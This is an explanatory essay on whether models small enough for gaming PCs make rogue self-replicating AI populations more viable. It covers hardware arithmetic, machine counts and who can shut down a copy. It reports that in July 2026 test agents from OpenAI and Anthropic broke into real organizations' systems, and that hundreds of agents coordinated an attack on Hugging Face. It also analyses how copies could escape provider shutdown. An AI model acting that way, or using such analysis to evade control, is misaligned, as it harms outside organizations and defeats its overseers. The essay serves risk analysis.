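# Consumer hardware and the viability of rogue AI populations

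## What is a rogue AI population, and why might consumer hardware matter to it?

A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents that keep running and copying themselves while no person or organization controls them. It is one form of what researchers call loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, uses that term for cases in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in February 2026 that a large gap still separated laboratory demonstrations from an agent that could robustly persist, and that the relevant abilities were improving.

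The most capable models run in datacenters operated by a fairly small number of companies, each of which can shut down whatever runs on its own machines. But smaller models keep gaining on larger ones, and some already run on a gaming computer. If a model that could sustain itself fit on such a computer, it would have many more places to run, and no cloud company could shut it down there. This argument has some gaps, which are easier to see once the terms are defined.

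### Terms

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, using examples, and the finished weights determine the model's output for a given input. Running the finished model to get output is called inference. Model names often include the number of parameters. For example, Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 27 billion.

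The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests over the network, so the provider can monitor the traffic and cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with a large enough computer can run them. Publication is irreversible, as Bengio and colleagues point out, because a hosting site can take a model down but cannot delete the copies people have already saved. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards.

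A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness (or "scaffold"), a program that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) describes a simple one. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions, and the model writes out its chosen action. The harness then carries out the action, adds the result to a running record, and sends the record back to the model for the next step.

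A copy is one running instance of the model together with its harness. Weights on a disk are not a copy, since nothing is executing them. A second session with a hosted model is not an independent copy, because the provider can end both sessions at once. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets a similar bar for self-replication. The agent has to put its weights, application code and runtime environment onto other machines without human supervision, and the result has to work.

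Copying is only part of what a population would need to do. Kinniment and colleagues, at the evaluation organization METR, coined a wider term for the rest, autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. An AI system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

- make money, by freelance work or by crime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
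- recognize when a strategy is failing and try another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately do not require that the system be able to steal its own weights from its developer, because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if the weights had already leaked. The weights of an open-weight model are already public.

### How one could begin

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Palisade Research, distinguishes two ways AI self-replication could begin. A person could deliberately release a self-replicating agent, or an agent could start replicating on its own initiative.

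Criminals and state-aligned hacking groups have obvious motives for releasing a rogue AI. Bengio and colleagues add people who think less human control over AI would be good, some perhaps because they are attached to a particular system. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider a milder case, in which a developer launches a self-funding agent for profit or as an open-ended experiment, then loses interest while the agent keeps running.

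An agent that starts by itself faces more obstacles. It needs some disposition to replicate, which could arise as misalignment, a tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. If it runs on a hosted model, it must also copy the weights off the host's servers or find a substitute. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also credit METR with defining "rogue replication" in 2024 as a distinct threat, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown.

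Once copies are running with nobody in charge, both kinds of population face the same problems of getting machines and losing them. We therefore don't need to settle how a rogue population started before asking whether it would last. The one complication is a person who keeps restarting copies as they fail. That person is keeping the population alive from outside, so it is doubtful that the population is rogue at all.

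### Segerie's version of the worry

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (2024), by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, then at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, is an influential informal statement of the worry. Segerie thought that people working on AI safety were neglecting ARA, and that open-weight release made the problem urgent.

His central test is whether an agent can continuously earn enough, without help, to rent the kind of chip it runs on, a graphics processor (GPU). If a GPU rents for $1 an hour, for example, the agent must earn $1 an hour. If it can, he writes, the result is "something like an exponential process". He expects the number of agents to level off at some point, but thinks this would not be very reassuring, since the remaining agents could resemble an endemic virus that is hard to shut down.

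The test is good but needs tightening. An agent that earns exactly $1 an hour, about $8,800 a year, covers its own rent but can't fund a second copy. At $1.50 an hour, two copies can pay for a third, and growth compounds as long as there is enough paid work. Agents also have expenses besides rent. Qu and colleagues say an agent breaks even when its expected revenue at least covers inference, outside tools, server rental, payment fees, and the cost of failures and retries. Failures and retries could be a large expense for an agent that makes many mistakes.

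Segerie's other argument is that the population would be hard to eradicate, even if the authorities took drastic action and every cloud provider restarted its machines. The original model would still be circulating on file-sharing networks, where individuals could download it and launch it again, and copies could hibernate on local computers. The population "only needs to persist in one place to spread again", so eradicating it would require removing it everywhere.

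When a dormant copy of a rogue AI restarts, the same population has survived, which shows that it is hard to eliminate. A person who downloads the weights and launches them starts a new population. That remains possible for any open-weight model whether or not an earlier population died out, so it doesn't show that a population is hard to eliminate.

He is open about his uncertainty. He expects early agents that can replicate but adapt poorly to be "very dumb", and thinks they might be stopped if they cause enough disruption. Later agents might also be able to hide and resist shutdown. For these he gives a 60% chance of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control, driven by selection, because copies that avoid removal survive to be copied again. Asked how long there was, he said it might be six months or five years. The six months passed long ago, and in April 2026 Qu and colleagues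 still wrote of the "current absence" of fully self-sovereign agents, which they attributed partly to economics. The five years are not yet over, and his view still has some support. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that cites him, repeats both the selection argument and the phrase "point of no return".

### The argument from consumer hardware

Segerie's agents mostly rent. Local computers come into his account as somewhere to wait out a purge. The argument from consumer hardware goes a step further and has the copies run there:

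1. Models capable enough to sustain themselves will fit on consumer machines.
2. A copy of such a model needs no datacenter.
3. It therefore has far more possible homes, and fewer parties are able to stop it.
4. So a population of such copies is more viable.

Consumer hardware can run increasingly capable AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models matching the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper by a RAND researcher, used benchmark results for over 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given score had dropped about tenfold in a year.

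But the premise requires models "capable enough to sustain themselves", and small models may not be. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to have optimized small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practice may be longer. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proven models under 30 billion parameters good enough for the fraud and disinformation campaigns in the study, which are arguably easier than indefinite self-support. Unlike a benchmark, earning a living also has no end point. Qu and colleagues stress that an agent working from its own earlier output tends to carry early mistakes forward, and an agent with no supervisor has nobody to catch them.

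Direct evidence on replication is still inconclusive. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the case for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed have conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of autonomous replication, and covers models only up to mid-2025.

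A model that fits on a consumer machine generally doesn't need a datacenter's memory or processing power. The objection from acquisition is that a copy must still get a computer, by paying for one, finding a person willing to lend one, or breaking into one. Air and colleagues, whose small open-weight models copied themselves between deliberately vulnerable test servers, think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable machines that are both reachable and exploitable. They note that few internet-facing servers have the right GPUs.

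Air and colleagues' claim about consumer hardware is also partly an inference. They ran the smaller models on an A100, a datacenter card with 80 gigabytes of memory. They count these models as within reach of consumer machines because the models have fewer than 40 billion parameters, a threshold taken from Epoch AI. It is reasonable to infer from this that the models would run on consumer machines, but it leaves open how well an agent would work on an ordinary household's computer, or how it would get there.

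If a rogue AI can run on consumer hardware, more machines could host it, and fewer parties could stop many copies at once. Each household machine has an owner who can unplug it. But a cloud provider can close every account it links to an agent, and the provider of a hosted model can refuse to serve it. Nobody has comparable reach across privately owned computers. Air and colleagues say of a replicating population that there is "no single off switch". Regulation that targets large amounts of computing power also fails to cover a small model on a consumer device. Puri gives the examples of American export controls on advanced chips and the European Union's threshold for training compute.

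One objection is that the copies could be detected. An off switch is unnecessary if owners and security software find the copies one by one, fast enough. A copy has to move a very large file onto each new machine and then use the graphics card heavily. Air and colleagues list both, along with network scanning, among the signs that could reveal it. They add that such activity is routine where people do machine learning. It may be much less so on a home computer, so moving out of the datacenter could make a copy more conspicuous, though it is uncertain whether owners would notice.

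### Three meanings of "viable"

Even if those objections fail, the argument's conclusion is ambiguous because "more viable" could mean any of three things, each requiring different evidence.

A population *persists somewhere* if at least one copy is still running, or is dormant where it will restart without a person's help. This is the least demanding of the three senses, and the one that applies to Segerie's remark about one place. A dozen copies that nobody ever notices would qualify. But a population that small is fragile. If copies appear only as fast as they disappear, it will eventually die out by chance, unless it has some reserve that removal does not reach.

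A population is *growing* when new copies appear faster than old ones vanish. Let *b* be the birth rate, meaning new working copies per existing copy per day, and *d* the removal rate, the share of copies lost per day. If both stay constant, a population of *N* copies becomes *N* × (1 + *b* − *d*)^*t* after *t* days. If ten copies are added and five lost each day for every hundred in existence, the population doubles in about two weeks. If five are added and ten lost, a thousand copies shrink to a single copy in about four and a half months. Qu and colleagues use the same condition, replication outpacing takedown, as their criterion for persistence. It is the right criterion for growth, but dormant copies could keep a population in existence for some time after it stopped growing.

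Consumer hardware could affect both rates. More suitable machines might raise *b*, if copies can get access to them, and the lack of a central off switch might lower *d*. But consumer hardware could instead lower *b* and raise *d* if home computers turn out to be slow or often switched off, or if copies on them are quickly detected.

*Being large or capable enough to matter.* Kinniment and colleagues had this in mind when they asked what an AI system might accomplish with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. They argue that at that scale even "low-tech" harms such as ransomware, blackmail and paying people to commit crimes could become serious. Qu and colleagues deny that rarity implies insignificance, citing early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which looked fringe but had lasting effects. These examples show that something can start small and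 still have large effects, but not that a population which stays small would do much. Segerie's critics have pressed him particularly on whether a rogue population would be large or capable enough to matter.

This last sense is in some tension with the other two. A model small enough to run on a household machine has more places to hide, but its small size also makes it likely to be weaker than the models that defenders can run in datacenters.

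## What size of model runs on a consumer machine, and how many such machines are there?

A consumer machine here means a computer sold to households, with at most two gaming graphics cards or a comparable amount of memory shared by the processor and graphics chip. The amount of memory determines which models fit on the machine, and the speed at which it can read that memory largely determines how fast they produce text.

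### Memory

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the number of bits that store each one, divided by eight. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, so a 27-billion-parameter model such as Qwen3.6-27B takes 27 × 16 / 8 = 54 GB. No gaming card has that much onboard memory (VRAM). Most current cards have 8, 12 or 16 GB, a few have 24 GB, and Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB.

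Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. A model with 27 billion parameters takes 27 GB at 8 bits per parameter and 13.5 GB at 4 bits.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Card that holds the 4-bit version with room to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | 8 GB |
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB | 12 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | 24 GB |
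| 33 billion | 66 GB | 33 GB | 16.5 GB | 24 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | two cards of 24 GB |

The 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter but needs a 24 GB card, partly because the usual 4-bit formats store more than the parameters. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so these formats also store a scaling factor for each small group of parameters. One 16-bit factor for every 32 parameters adds half a bit per parameter, which brings the model to about 15.2 GB. That nearly fills a 16 GB card before the model has any text to work on.

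A model also needs memory for its context, the text it is working on. Context is measured in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. For each token, the model stores intermediate results called keys and values to avoid recomputing them at every step. A typical 32-billion-parameter design has 64 layers, each storing eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number. That comes to 64 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or about a quarter of a megabyte per token. A context of 32,000 tokens takes 8.4 GB, and one of 128,000 takes about 34 GB, more than the RTX 5090's total memory. Some newer designs need several times less because only some of their layers keep keys and values for the whole context.

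Epoch AI's list of models that fit on a single RTX 5090 includes several with about 33 billion parameters, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. A model of this size needs 33 GB at 8 bits, slightly more than the card's memory, so it has to be quantized to fewer bits. The 4-bit version takes about 18.6 GB, including scaling factors. This leaves room for roughly 50,000 tokens of context on the RTX 5090, or 20,000 on a 24 GB card. Developers normally report benchmark scores for the weights as published, so a quantized copy on a gaming card may perform somewhat worse than the listed score suggests.

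Some computers share one pool of memory between the processor and the graphics chip instead of having separate VRAM. Apple's computers work this way, as do PCs with AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips, which come with up to 128 GB. A machine with 128 GB is expensive but still a consumer product, and it could hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits or a 120-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

### Speed

A standard model, called a dense model, uses all of its parameters for every token it produces. The machine therefore has to read the full set of weights from memory once per token, which sets an upper limit on speed:

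tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The RTX 5090 has 512 data lines to its memory, each carrying 28 gigabits per second, for a total bandwidth of 512 × 28 / 8 = 1,792 GB per second. The 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits, so this bandwidth limits it to 1,792 / 13.5, or about 133 tokens per second.

An ordinary laptop with DDR5-5600 memory transfers 128 bits at a time, 5.6 billion times a second, or 89.6 GB per second. At that rate, it can generate at most about 6.6 tokens per second with the same model. It would need 32 GB of memory, since the operating system and the owner's programs also take up space.

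Real speeds are lower, and they fall as the context grows because the machine must also read the stored keys and values. In the 33-billion-parameter example, a context of 32,000 tokens adds 8.4 GB to the 16.5 GB of weights and cuts the RTX 5090's limit from about 109 tokens per second to 72.

For a job that requires writing 100,000 tokens, the RTX 5090 needs at least 13 minutes and the laptop more than four hours. A person at the keyboard would find that intolerable, but a rogue agent may have nobody waiting, and the laptop could still produce up to 570,000 tokens if left on all day. Slowness therefore doesn't prevent a copy from persisting, but it matters much more for growth, because a slow copy earns less per day, takes longer to set up another copy, and is more likely to lose its machine before it finishes.

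Reading new text has a different bottleneck, the machine's processing power. A dense model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, or 54 billion for the 27-billion-parameter model. A laptop that sustained a trillion operations per second would take 27 minutes to read 30,000 tokens. Agents read a lot because every web page or error log a tool returns goes into the context. An agent on a laptop would therefore be slower than the limit on writing speed alone suggests.

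### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into blocks called experts. For each token, a small routing component selects a few experts to run. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B, also on Epoch AI's list, has about 31 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token.

At 4 bits, the machine reads about 1.5 GB per token instead of 15.5 GB, which raises the laptop's limit to about 60 tokens per second, compared with fewer than six for a dense model of the same total size. The loss in quality is small, at least on benchmarks. In Epoch AI's table, Qwen3 30B-A3B scores 62% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the dense Qwen3 32B, released the same day, scores 67%.

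The memory requirement doesn't change, because the router may choose different experts for the next token and all of them need to be ready. A machine can keep some experts on disk, but fetching them when the router selects them is far slower than reading them from memory.

Mixture-of-experts models suit machines that have plenty of fairly slow memory. For example, a 128 GB computer with an AMD Ryzen AI Max chip has a memory bandwidth of about 256 GB per second. A dense model with 120 billion parameters would fit at 4 bits per parameter, but the bandwidth would limit it to about four tokens per second. The limit would be about 100 tokens per second for a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size that used 5 billion parameters per token.

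### What quantization and a short context cost an agent

Quantization rounds a model's parameters, so that each can take only 256 values at 8 bits or 16 at 4 bits. The rounding slightly shifts every calculation the model makes, sometimes enough to change which token it produces. At 8 bits, the loss of quality is usually very small. At 4 bits, it is often small on short questions but can be considerably larger when the input is long, and it varies with the model and the method of rounding. A 4-bit model's good score on short questions is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on a task that lasts hours.

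Small losses also compound over a long task. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and quantization lowers this to 98%. The chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake falls from 37% to 13%. These rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the task. An agent that notices failed steps and retries them would lose less, but retries use more tokens, which a slow machine takes longer to generate.

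Even so, quantization is usually worthwhile, because a larger model at 4 bits tends to outperform a smaller one at 16 bits in the same amount of memory. But a copy on a gaming card is still somewhat worse than the published model.

Puri's estimates don't include this loss. He set his limit for small models at 30 billion parameters partly because quantization lets models of that size run on cheap hardware, but he measured their computing needs at 16 bits. His hardware estimates are therefore conservative, since a quantized model would need less memory, but his simulations don't measure whether it would do the work as well.

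A short context can also make an agent lose track of its earlier work. In the simple harness that Kinniment and colleagues describe, the model receives a running record of everything done so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the 20,000-token context that fits on a 24 GB card is full after 20 steps. The harness must then delete old entries or have the model summarize them, and either can lose something the agent needs later, such as which approaches have already failed. An agent can save notes to a file, but it has to know when to check them.

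Quantizing the keys and values to 8 bits would double the context to about 40,000 tokens but add further rounding error. Switching to a 14-billion-parameter model would instead leave room on the same card for a context several times longer. An agent on a household machine therefore has to give up some quality to keep more of its own work in context. A datacenter copy faces the same tradeoff but has far more memory.

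### Counting the machines

The best public evidence on how many suitable machines exist is the monthly hardware survey by Valve, which runs the PC games store Steam. It covers only gamers' computers. Most office desktops and cheap laptops have no separate graphics card, so applying the survey's percentages to every PC in the world would greatly overstate the number of suitable machines. The survey also misses some suitable machines, such as Macs with a lot of shared memory whose owners don't play games.

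*Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the Steam survey's VRAM shares for November 2026 as 35.01% for 8 GB, 20.81% for 12 GB, 17.07% for 16 GB and 2.32% for 24 GB. DonanımHaber's *En popüler ekran kartları belli oldu*, a Turkish report on the same survey, gives the same shares for 8, 12 and 16 GB.

Converting these shares into numbers of machines requires a count of Steam users. According to TechPowerUp, Valve last confirmed one in 2021, when Steam had 132 million monthly users. tbreak's *Steam Estimated at 200 Million Monthly Users, Over 50% Larger Than PlayStation* gives a more recent figure from the analyst Simon Carless, who estimated about 198 million for late 2025. He extrapolated from Steam's legally required disclosure of 31.1 million users in the European Union and from bandwidth data. The table uses both figures and assumes one machine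 per user.

| VRAM of at least | Largest 4-bit model that fits comfortably | Share of Steam machines | If 132 million | If 198 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | about 8 billion parameters | 75.2% | 99 million | 149 million |
| 12 GB | about 14 billion | 40.2% | 53 million | 80 million |
| 16 GB | about 20 billion | 19.4% | 26 million | 38 million |
| 24 GB | about 33 billion | 2.3% | 3 million | 5 million |

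The shares include only the four sizes above, so they omit the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070* that the card made up 0.60% of the survey in December 2025. Including it would add about a million machines to each row.

There are more machines than users. Valve's data, summarized by gamedevreports in *Valve*, show that more than half of active users played on more than one device in 2025, but many of the extra machines are probably handhelds or older laptops.

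The VRAM shares are a bigger problem because they have moved implausibly fast. According to TechRadar (2026), cards with 16 GB made up 6.8% of the survey in August 2025, and by July 2026 36% of users had 16 GB or more. The 16 GB category itself was at 25.90% that July. That rise of 19 percentage points would mean 25 to 38 million more machines with 16 GB cards in less than a year. Manufacturers ship only a few tens of millions of desktop graphics cards a year across all memory sizes, and many of those have 8 or 12 GB.

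Lilly (2026), in *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story*, doubted the July figure for a similar reason. The two most common graphics chips in the survey had 12 GB and 8 GB. The first chip available with 16 GB was well down the list, and the survey doesn't separate its 16 GB version from its 8 GB version. Lilly guessed that Steam was counting integrated graphics with shared memory, or misreading ordinary system memory as VRAM.

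The November survey then showed the 16 GB share falling by 9.28 points in one month, equivalent to 12 to 18 million machines. A change in the sample or the counting method is much more likely to explain the drop than new purchases, because owners don't replace cards anywhere near that fast. IT之家, however, attributes it to the rapid spread of new mainstream cards. PC Gamer reported in early 2026 that Valve had fixed a bug that misreported VRAM on some cards, and that on machines with several display adapters Steam would now report the one with the most memory.

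Counting individual card models avoids most of the confusion over shared memory. In Mujtaba's figures for December 2025, the RTX 5070 Ti and RTX 5080, which both have 16 GB, had shares of 1.94% and 1.68%. Adding the RTX 5090 brings the total to 4.22%, or roughly 6 to 8 million machines. This is a low estimate because it leaves out AMD's cards and all older ones. A reasonable range for gaming machines with at least 16 GB of VRAM is therefore 6 to 40 million, of which a few million have 24 GB or more.

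Far fewer are on at any one time. Steam's record for simultaneous users is 42 million, according to gamedevreports. If the November shares applied to them, about 8 million of their machines would have had at least 16 GB, and about 1 million would have had 24 GB. Up to 13.9 million users were playing at once, which keeps the graphics card busy. More machines will have been on without Steam running, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many machines a copy could use at a given hour.

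Machines without a large graphics card may also qualify if slow operation is acceptable. In the November survey, 37.38% of machines had 32 GB of system memory, which is 49 to 74 million machines under the same assumptions. Many of them could run Qwen3 30B-A3B at a usable speed, though those with older DDR4 memory would reach little more than half the laptop speeds above. Some of the 32 GB machines also have large graphics cards, so the two counts can't be added together.

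The estimate depends mostly on how large a model a rogue agent needs. If it needs a model with 33 billion parameters running on a graphics card, a few million gaming machines qualify. If 14 billion is enough, the number is over 50 million, and at 8 billion it is around 100 million or more. Progress in small models can therefore increase the number of suitable machines much faster than hardware sales can, provided that models of that size are capable enough. These figures count existing machines, almost all of which already have owners with other uses for them.

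### A frontier-size copy

The largest hosted models need far more memory than a consumer machine has. Their developers rarely publish parameter counts, so any estimate of their size is partly a guess. An informal estimate from a forum discussion puts a frontier model's weights at perhaps 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter, which implies about 10 trillion parameters. A standard AI server contains eight Nvidia H100 datacenter cards with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in total. Eight such servers would barely hold the weights, and the forum estimate is eight to twelve servers.

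The true figure could be considerably smaller for some models. For example, Epoch AI's table lists the 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which would take 900 GB at 4 bits per parameter and fit on two servers.

An eight-card H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a copy that occupied eight to twelve servers could draw 80 to 120 kilowatts. An RTX 5090 draws at most about 575 watts. Splitting the 5 TB of weights across gaming machines would take more than 200 cards with 24 GB each, all switched on at the same time and exchanging data over home internet connections for every token.

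## What does a copy gain by not needing a datacenter?

A copy on a gaming computer has to use a much weaker model than a copy that fills several servers, but it avoids most of the companies that could otherwise shut it down. How much this helps depends on which controls the copy no longer faces and how well those controls work today.

### Who can stop a copy

An agent could send requests to a hosted model from a harness on a small server, run an open-weight model on a GPU rented in a datacenter, or run an open-weight model on a household computer.

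With a hosted model, the provider has the most control. At every step, the provider receives the agent's goal, past actions and plans as readable text, which gives it another chance to notice the agent. The provider can train the model to refuse certain requests, block those requests before they reach the model, limit how many requests an account may send, ask for proof of identity, or close the account. It can also apply a new rule to every customer at once, which would catch all the copies that behave alike, wherever their harnesses run. The provider will still miss some agents, because much of what a self-supporting agent does looks like ordinary work.

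A copy that runs its own model on a rented GPU doesn't need a model provider. Its requests don't pass through an outside filter, and only the hardware limits their speed. The model may still refuse some tasks unless someone has retrained it. The rental company can close the account, wipe the machine or cut the power. But it normally knows much less about the agent than a model provider would, since it sees a paying customer with a busy GPU and doesn't read the model's output. In *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax suggests that hosting companies look for servers that call model providers unusually often. This would miss a server running its own model, because it makes no such calls.

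Billing constrains an agent even if nobody detects it, because an agent that can't pay for the next hour loses its GPU. Identity checks are a weaker control because they establish who opened an account, not who is using it. If an agent uses its owner's account or a stolen one, a person has already passed the check.

On a household computer, the copy has no account to lose, no rent to pay and no identity check to pass. The owner pays for the electricity, about 14 kilowatt-hours a day for an RTX 5090 at full power. But the owner can unplug the machine or reinstall its operating system, and security software might remove the copy.

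| Means of control | Hosted model | Rented datacenter GPU | Consumer machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Provider's filters and the model's training | The model's training, which a user can remove | The model's training, which a user can remove |
| Rate limits | Provider | None beyond the speed of the hardware | None beyond the speed of the hardware |
| Account closure | Provider, and the host of the harness | Rental company | Nobody |
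| Billing | Provider charges for each token | Rental company charges for each hour | Owner pays for electricity |
| Identity checks | Provider and payment company | Rental company and payment company | Nobody |
| Physical access | Provider | Rental company or datacenter operator | Owner |

Physical access is the only outside control in the table that remains after both moves, and it shifts from a company with thousands of machines to a household with one or two.

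This matters even if household copies disappear as often on average. Suppose a provider has a 1% chance each day of discovering a population that depends on its model and cutting it off completely. The chance that the population survives a year is 0.99^365, or about 2.6%, whether it has ten copies or ten million. Suppose instead that each copy runs on a separate household machine and has its own 1% chance each day of losing that machine. A population of 1,000 then loses about ten copies a day. The average daily loss is 1% in both cases, but the household population has almost no chance of losing every copy in one day.

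The calculation assumes that household machines fail independently. An antivirus company that learns to recognize one copy could remove copies from many machines at once, which would bring back some of the shared risk.

Ordinary malware shows how hard it can be to eliminate something spread over many private computers. Eggsyntax gives the example of Emotet, a malware network that police from eight countries attacked in 2021 by seizing servers and making arrests. It was spreading again within a year. A population of AI copies that each ran their own model might be harder still to eliminate, because it might have no central servers to seize.

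Some controls don't depend on where the model runs. If a copy breaks into a company's systems, the company can revoke the stolen passwords. If it sells something, the marketplace and the payment company can close its accounts. Eggsyntax thinks card payments would be fairly easy to cut off but is unsure about cryptocurrency, since agents might switch to new tokens faster than anyone could shut down the old ones. A household copy can avoid most of these companies if it only keeps itself running, but it has to deal with them if it tries to earn money or expand.

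### Copying an agent without copying its model

An agent can reproduce without copying any model weights. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular in early 2026, stores what distinguishes each agent, including its personality and instructions, in a few text files. The rest is public software and a model, which usually runs on a provider's servers. Eggsyntax estimates that these files total about 50 KB and calls an agent that spreads by copying them a "personality self-replicator".

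In the post's example, a user, Alice, tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud server. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account to create the server, installs OpenClaw, adds its own files and starts the new instance. This isn't sinister, because Alice asked for it and can delete the server in the morning. Eggsyntax worries about the same process when the user has stopped paying attention or no longer controls the server.

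Text files are far easier to move than weights. On a slow home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, a megabyte of text, enough for the agent's files and much of its history, takes less than a second. The 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes three hours. A terabyte of weights, the size of a 500-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, takes more than nine days. An agent that uses an open-weight model can skip the upload if the new machine downloads the weights from a public site, but that machine still needs enough memory to run them.

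An agent that multiplies by copying its text files still depends on a model provider, which can cut off every instance that uses its model. Each instance also has to keep paying for tokens. A commenter on the post estimated that one unit of the cryptocurrency ether could buy a new agent about 500 million tokens to use while it tried to become self-supporting. Split among a hundred new agents, the same money would buy each of them 5 million. The commenter thought that would probably be enough, and that splitting the money would be worthwhile because one agent could lose its wallet without affecting the other 99. A copy on a household machine doesn't have to buy tokens, so it can keep running without earning anything for as long as it keeps the machine.

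Eggsyntax lists four main ways to stop a personality self-replicator. The hosting company can turn off its server, the model provider can block it, financial companies can cut off its money, or someone can use a security flaw in the harness to disable it. The model provider's block would reach the most instances, but an agent can switch to another provider, and its text files will work with a different model.

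The protection that providers offer therefore depends on how many models can function as long-running agents. In March 2026, eggsyntax thought that only the most sophisticated ones could, and that open-weight models were still bad at long tasks. If so, a handful of companies could together stop most of the agents. Eggsyntax gave this as a major reason for not expecting the first wave to be very harmful, and put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 below 20%, leaving aside scams that people start.

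As open-weight models improve, the providers lose this power. Eggsyntax expects shutdown to range from simple to very difficult. It would be very difficult if the agent used an open-weight model and ran on a network of machines that no single company controls. A project called Moltbunker advertised such a network for agents, although eggsyntax suspected it was a cryptocurrency scam and would never work.

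A partial crackdown could also backfire, according to the comments, much as an incomplete course of antibiotics can leave resistant bacteria behind. If only the providers of hosted models act, the agents that survive will be those that can run without them. An agent might spread as text files as long as some provider serves it, then continue from the same files on a local model. Eggsyntax expects the distinction between copying a personality and copying a model to fade at about that stage. Eggsyntax also thinks a misaligned agent would usually do better running its own model, because it would be harder to shut down.

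### Where the models ran in the July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These were real intrusions by capable agents, so they help show how much control a developer has over a model running on machines the developer can reach.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents reached the internet starting July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, between July 11 and 13. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but their models ran in OpenAI's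 own research environment.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them, because so many stopped at once and none had been discussing a budget about to run out. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and contacted Modal, a cloud company, to remove them from a customer's application they had taken over.

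OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20, a day after an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems. It then stopped the test and cut off the environment's outbound network access. By July 23 it had reported all work involving that family of research models shut down and had locked the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference for the research model and its derivatives, but it found one more version still in use on July 29.

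Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop every agent it knew about within days, without anyone else's permission. Nobody could do that to 1,200 copies each running on a different household computer. Hugging Face could still have locked them out by revoking its passwords, but the copies would have kept running and could have looked for another target.

The same incident shows that a central off switch does little until someone decides to use it. OpenAI's monitoring detected related activity on June 27, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. The agents reached the internet on July 8, and OpenAI stopped the evaluation twelve days later.

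Anthropic's cases had an even longer delay. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, and it found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, affecting three organizations. The earliest was from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet, although the prompt told the models it wasn't. Anthropic says Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in any of the runs.

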